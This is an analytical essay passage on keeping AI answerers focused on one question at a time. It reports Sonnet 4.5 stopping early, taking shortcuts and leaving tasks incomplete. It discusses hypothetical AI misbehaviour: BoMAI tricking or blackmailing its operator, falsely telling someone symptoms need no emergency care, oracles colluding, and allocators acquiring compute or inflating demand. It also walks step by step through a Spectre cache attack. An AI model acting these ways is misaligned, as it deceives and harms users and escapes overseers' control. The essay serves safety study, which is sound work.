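A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noticed that the model kept track of this limit. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model began to summarise its progress and wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be the end of the window. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete while it still had plenty of room. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety".

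From the outside, this could look like an answerer holding back computation for later. But unused room in a context window doesn't carry over to the next task, so stopping early saves nothing for it. (The operator may spend less on tokens, but the model doesn't get the difference.)

The current task is enough to explain the behaviour. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success if it wraps up now and a 90% chance if it continues, but its work is worthless if it runs out of room before finishing. Continuing is better as long as the chance of running out is below one third. If the real chance is 5%, continuing succeeds about 86% of the time. A model that wrongly puts the chance at 50% will expect continuing to succeed only 45% of the time, so this error alone leads it to wrap up when it should continue.

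Cognition's observations fit this explanation well. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Instructions not to stop early helped only when Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt as well as the beginning. Switching on a window of a million tokens while capping actual use at 200,000 worked best. The model then behaved normally, although it had no more usable tokens than before, so its belief about the limit had caused the earlier behaviour.

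A controller without a language model can make a similar mistake. Kashaniyan and Jannesari's controller overestimated how much energy answering the questions would use.

The behaviour also faded quickly. Anthropic found it so strong in Sonnet 4.5 that summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough on long tasks, and its engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a written handover. With Claude Opus 4.5, the problem had largely gone and the resets were no longer needed. This suggests that early stopping was a quirk of how Anthropic had trained one model. If it came from a general tendency of capable systems to conserve resources, we'd expect a more capable model to do it more.

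Sonnet 4.5 had another habit that comes closer to stockpiling. Without being told to, it wrote notes and summaries to files, both for the user and for its own later reference, and it wrote more of them near the end of its context window. Files can outlast that window, so the notes could help with later work. Sometimes the model used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem, a sacrifice that an answerer with a cross-question objective might make.

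The timing, though, suggests that the notes were meant to help the model finish its current task. A long programming task can outlast the context window, and a model about to lose its context needs notes to continue. Cognition suspects that training had taught the model to store its progress outside the conversation. The notes left out important details, and performance got worse when Cognition relied on them in place of its own memory system. A habit of writing notes would explain all of this, including the wasted tokens, whereas a model deliberately investing in later tasks should have been more careful about what it wrote down.

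## Which designs keep questions separate, and what do they cost?

Five designs keep an answerer from working for later questions, either by cutting the links between questions or by giving it no interest in the later ones.

| Design | What it cuts | What it leaves open | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all state after each answer | Stored results | Shared budget, training updates | Reuse of earlier work |
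| Fix each question's budget from outside | Shared budget | Stored results, training updates | Moving compute to where it helps most |
| Put the allocator outside the answering model | The model's control over the shared budget | Stored results, training updates, the model's influence on the allocator | Some accuracy, if the allocator judges questions less well than the model could |
| Let the model read memory but not write it | The model's control over what later questions inherit | Shared budget, training updates | Lessons from the model's own work |
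| Learn from past questions but optimize only the present one | The model's interest in later questions | All three links | Any preparation that costs accuracy now |

None of these stops an answer from changing what people ask next.

### Erasing, rationing and read-only memory

In the two-day example, an answerer that loses its state overnight can still save 60 units, but it can't keep the general method, so its expected number of right answers falls from 8.85 to 7.85. Working out the method again for each question would take 33 units, more than the 12 it needs without the method.

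The operator can recover the whole loss by giving the answerer all ten of tomorrow's questions as one batch and erasing its state only afterwards. The method takes 30 units and the ten questions take 3 each, which together use exactly the 60 units saved. The answerer then has a reason to prepare for later questions in the batch, but nothing it stores outlasts the batch. The amount of compute lost by erasing therefore depends a lot on what the operator treats as a single question.

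Fixing each question's compute budget gives up the gains from moving compute between questions. When three questions shared 6 units, giving each question two units produced 1.64 expected right answers, while the best allocation produced 1.80. The budgets also must not depend on what the answerer does. Otherwise, an answerer with a cross-question objective may use up compute it doesn't need so that its next allowance stays high, as government departments sometimes do with money at the end of a financial year.

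An external allocator can reach the 1.80 while the model responds only to a penalty for using compute. But the allocator needs information about each question, some of which may come from the model. Even Zhai and colleagues' simple classifier relies partly on the model's uncertainty.

Read-only memory is difficult to achieve. Zhou and colleagues discard the curator's briefing after each task, but the same model that carries out a task also judges whether to store its record. The model can therefore influence what later tasks inherit through both what it does and what it approves. Preventing this would require a different judge to choose what goes into the store, and the system would then learn less from its own successes.

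Deciding late what matters in past work doesn't have to take much compute, though. Zhou and colleagues report that their approach used 50% to 56% fewer input tokens than systems that summarise each task as it ends.

### What survives an erasure

Computer processors show how hard it can be to erase everything. A processor often can't tell which instruction comes next until a value arrives from memory, which can take several hundred clock cycles. In *speculative execution*, the processor saves a checkpoint, predicts which instructions will come next, and runs them while it waits. If the prediction is right, it keeps the results, and if not, it goes back to the checkpoint. This is precomputation in Horvitz's sense, on a scale of nanoseconds.

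Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the processor undid them. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that it didn't undo everything. When the processor returns to the checkpoint, it restores its registers but not its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

One of their attacks works on a program that checks whether a position x lies within a list before reading the list at x.

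1. The attacker calls the program many times with valid positions, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then gives a position outside the list, where a secret byte is stored, and makes sure that the list's length isn't in the cache. The processor has to wait for it, so it guesses that x is valid and reads the secret.
3. Still guessing, the processor multiplies the secret by 256 and reads a second list at that position. If the secret is 75, it loads position 19,200 into the cache.
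4. The processor discovers its mistake and goes back to the checkpoint, but position 19,200 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times reads from the second list. The fast one reveals the secret.

Kocher and colleagues used such attacks to read the entire memory of a test program and, from JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, a browser's memory. Processors from Intel, AMD and ARM were vulnerable. The researchers thought sound fixes would require changing the processors themselves.

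Turning speculation off would give up the speed it provides, and narrower fixes can also slow a processor. Hu, He and Lee (2023) note in *SoK*, a review of hardware defences, that software patches can slow a processor considerably, while hardware defences could slow it much less. According to *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), proposed fixes moved from software towards hardware between 2018 and 2023, partly because hardware fixes tended to perform better and partly because designers had rarely given software any control over speculation. This suggests that separation slows a processor less when designers build it in than when they add it later.

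An answerer's operator could make the same mistake by deleting the conversation and notes but leaving the prompt cache. A reply that starts unusually quickly could then reveal that an earlier request began with the same text.

The comparison is limited because a Spectre attack needs an attacker who wants the secret. An answerer could use a leftover cache to affect later questions, but it has no reason to if it is myopic per question. Closing every such channel matters most when designers can't tell whether the answerer is myopic.

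### An agent that remembers but doesn't plan ahead

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents the most developed theory of an answerer that learns from past questions but acts only for the present one. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner designed to have no incentive to take over the world to control its own reward.

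BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps count as zero reward.

An episode has m steps, numbered from 0. At step j, BoMAI maximises the expected value of

rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁, given everything it has observed in this and all earlier episodes.

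BoMAI maximizes reward only within the current episode, but it uses information from all earlier episodes. It can therefore use what it learned from a thousand past questions without giving any weight to the next one. Processors outside the room are useless to it because it cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize.

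This has to be true, and BoMAI also has to believe it. Suppose one model of the world predicts that reward is whatever the operator types, and another predicts that it is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past equally well. But under the second, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an AI won't necessarily behave safely just because a causal diagram of its setup looks safe.

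The solution is to make BoMAI favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs five extra cells starts with 1/100,000 of the weight, other things being equal. Between episodes, models can use unlimited memory. A model can therefore save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during the episode and updating it afterwards. BoMAI has no incentive to influence a world that its model treats as frozen.

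*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an extended version of the paper, also penalises the number of internal states a model has, because doubling that number is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

### What the theorem needs and what it proves

The safety result depends on these assumptions.

- BoMAI gives some initial probability to the true model of the world and to the true behaviour of a human mentor, who is separate from the operator.
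- Any sufficiently accurate model in which present rewards depend on the outside effects of present actions needs more memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Cohen and colleagues then prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless world-models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. In these models, outside events caused by an episode's actions don't affect that episode's rewards. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

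Learning to do this well takes some exploration, which may lower reward now for the sake of better predictions later. BoMAI's planner never chooses to explore. A separate formula gives the mentor control of a whole episode with probability

p = the smaller of 1 and η × (expected information gain),

where η is a constant. The mentor's role fades because there is only so much to learn. The expected gain is at least p/η and the mentor takes over with probability p, so each episode yields at least p²/η of information on average. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the sum of all the p² must be finite too, and p has to shrink towards zero.

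The system as a whole therefore invests in later episodes, even though the planner's objective doesn't include them. The formula controls how much the system invests in learning, just as an external allocator controls how much compute each question gets.

### Objections to the boxed agent

BoMAI cannot be built as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The theory also puts no limit on this computation, so BoMAI always finds the best plan for the episode and never has to decide how much compute to use on a question. A practical version would need a compute budget, and the theorem does not cover who should set it.

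The memory assumption has little evidence behind it. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks and found that agents for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but it is little evidence about the particular models that BoMAI must reject.

The safety result also covers only the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Wei Dai raised a possible problem with this in the online discussion of the paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. A short program might describe a simulated universe whose inhabitants accurately predict what BoMAI will observe. If BoMAI used that program as its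 world-model, those inhabitants could influence its actions. Dai received $120 for this objection, the largest prize offered for comments.

Even a perfectly myopic BoMAI would aim for answers that convince the operator, and these may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues think the operator could deal with this by asking for the best argument against a proposal in the next episode, when BoMAI would have no incentive to defend its earlier answer. They worry more about blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They argue that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could avoid the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room. This argument holds only if the operator would recognise every action that serves the threat.

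The room creates another bad incentive, which a commenter illustrated with a medical question. If the operator asks whether some symptoms need emergency treatment and the right answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because a yes would make the operator leave, which ends the reward.

The hardest step for current systems is getting an objective like BoMAI's. Cohen and colleagues write it directly into the planning rule, but training a language model on one question at a time doesn't guarantee that its objective will be limited to the current question. Rubi and Johannes point out that even a myopic model might act to help with other questions if it reasons about its copies.

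### Episodes that end before anyone reads the answer

BoMAI's operator has to give the reward before leaving the room, so the reward can't depend on whether a forecast later comes true. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a *counterfactual oracle* that can wait for the outcome. Usually the operator shuts the oracle down with zero reward as soon as it answers, and only then reads the answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If E is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward for predicting o when the true value is F could be

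−E × (F − o)².

The oracle can gain only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no incentive to word the answer in a way that brings easier questions or more compute.

This separation makes training inefficient because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If the operator erases 1% of all answers, 1,000 training examples take 100,000 questions, and the operator has to do without those 1,000 answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so the operator doesn't have to erase any real answers.

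The answers also predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When a prediction was published, the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

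Reusing answers can undo the separation. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would be tempted to ask again anyway, perhaps rewording the question, because they want the answer. An answer cache could cause a similar leak, so erased answers would have to stay out of any memory that later questions can use.

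Using a separate oracle for each question doesn't always keep the questions separate either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts an oracle to a list of safe answers. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, which allows 32 answers, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The operator could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If the operator can check the answer only as a whole, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefit. The operator therefore has to check and reward each part before asking for the next. This rules out working on the parts in parallel and asking questions whose parts can't be checked separately.

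### Does the problem move to the allocator?

An external allocator divides compute among the questions, which keeps later questions out of the answering model's objective. But if designers build or train the allocator to maximise the total score across questions, it has the same incentive to secure compute that the model would have had.

The usual reply is that an allocator can be much simpler than an answerer. A workable one might be a single line of code that updates the price λ after each question:

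new λ = old λ + k × (units used − units planned), but never below zero.

With k at 0.001, a question that uses 40 units when the plan was 20 raises the price from 0.05 to 0.07. An engineer can read the rule and work out what it will do in every case. The rule only outputs a price and doesn't search for anything, so it will never produce a plan to acquire processors.

This is a good reply for a rule like that one, but designers have reasons to replace the rule with a language model. The rule reacts only after compute use has departed from the plan, whereas a language model could read the conversation and predict what the user will ask next. If that model were trained to maximize total accuracy over a stream, it would have both an objective that spans questions and the ability to understand its situation. It would also be about as hard to inspect as the answerer.

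The reply also fails if the allocator can do more than divide a fixed pool. Many cloud services let software rent more machines when demand rises. A simple rule with that permission would acquire more compute without planning to, because its designers built the behaviour in. A learned allocator with the same permission might also find ways to make demand look higher than it is.

The separation also fails if one network both allocates compute and answers questions. Rewarding it for allocating well would then change the same weights that answer the questions, and could train it to save compute while answering or to optimize for later questions.

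Even an allocator that only sets budgets can affect the outside world, because budgets change the answers users get. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and the system answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly. Average accuracy is 65%. If the allocator cuts the budget for hard questions, accuracy on them might fall to 30%, and half of the people who ask them might leave. Easy questions would then outnumber hard ones by two to one, and average accuracy would rise to 70%. An allocator that learned from its average accuracy in live use could learn this policy without anyone intending it, much as the news recommenders that Krueger and colleagues simulated changed their own audiences.

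Scoring the allocator on the number of right answers would remove this incentive, because the number falls when users leave, but it would reward attracting more easy questions. A safer option is to train the allocator on a fixed set of past questions, as Zhai and colleagues did, so that nothing it does in training can change who asks. However, it then can't adapt when the mix of questions changes.
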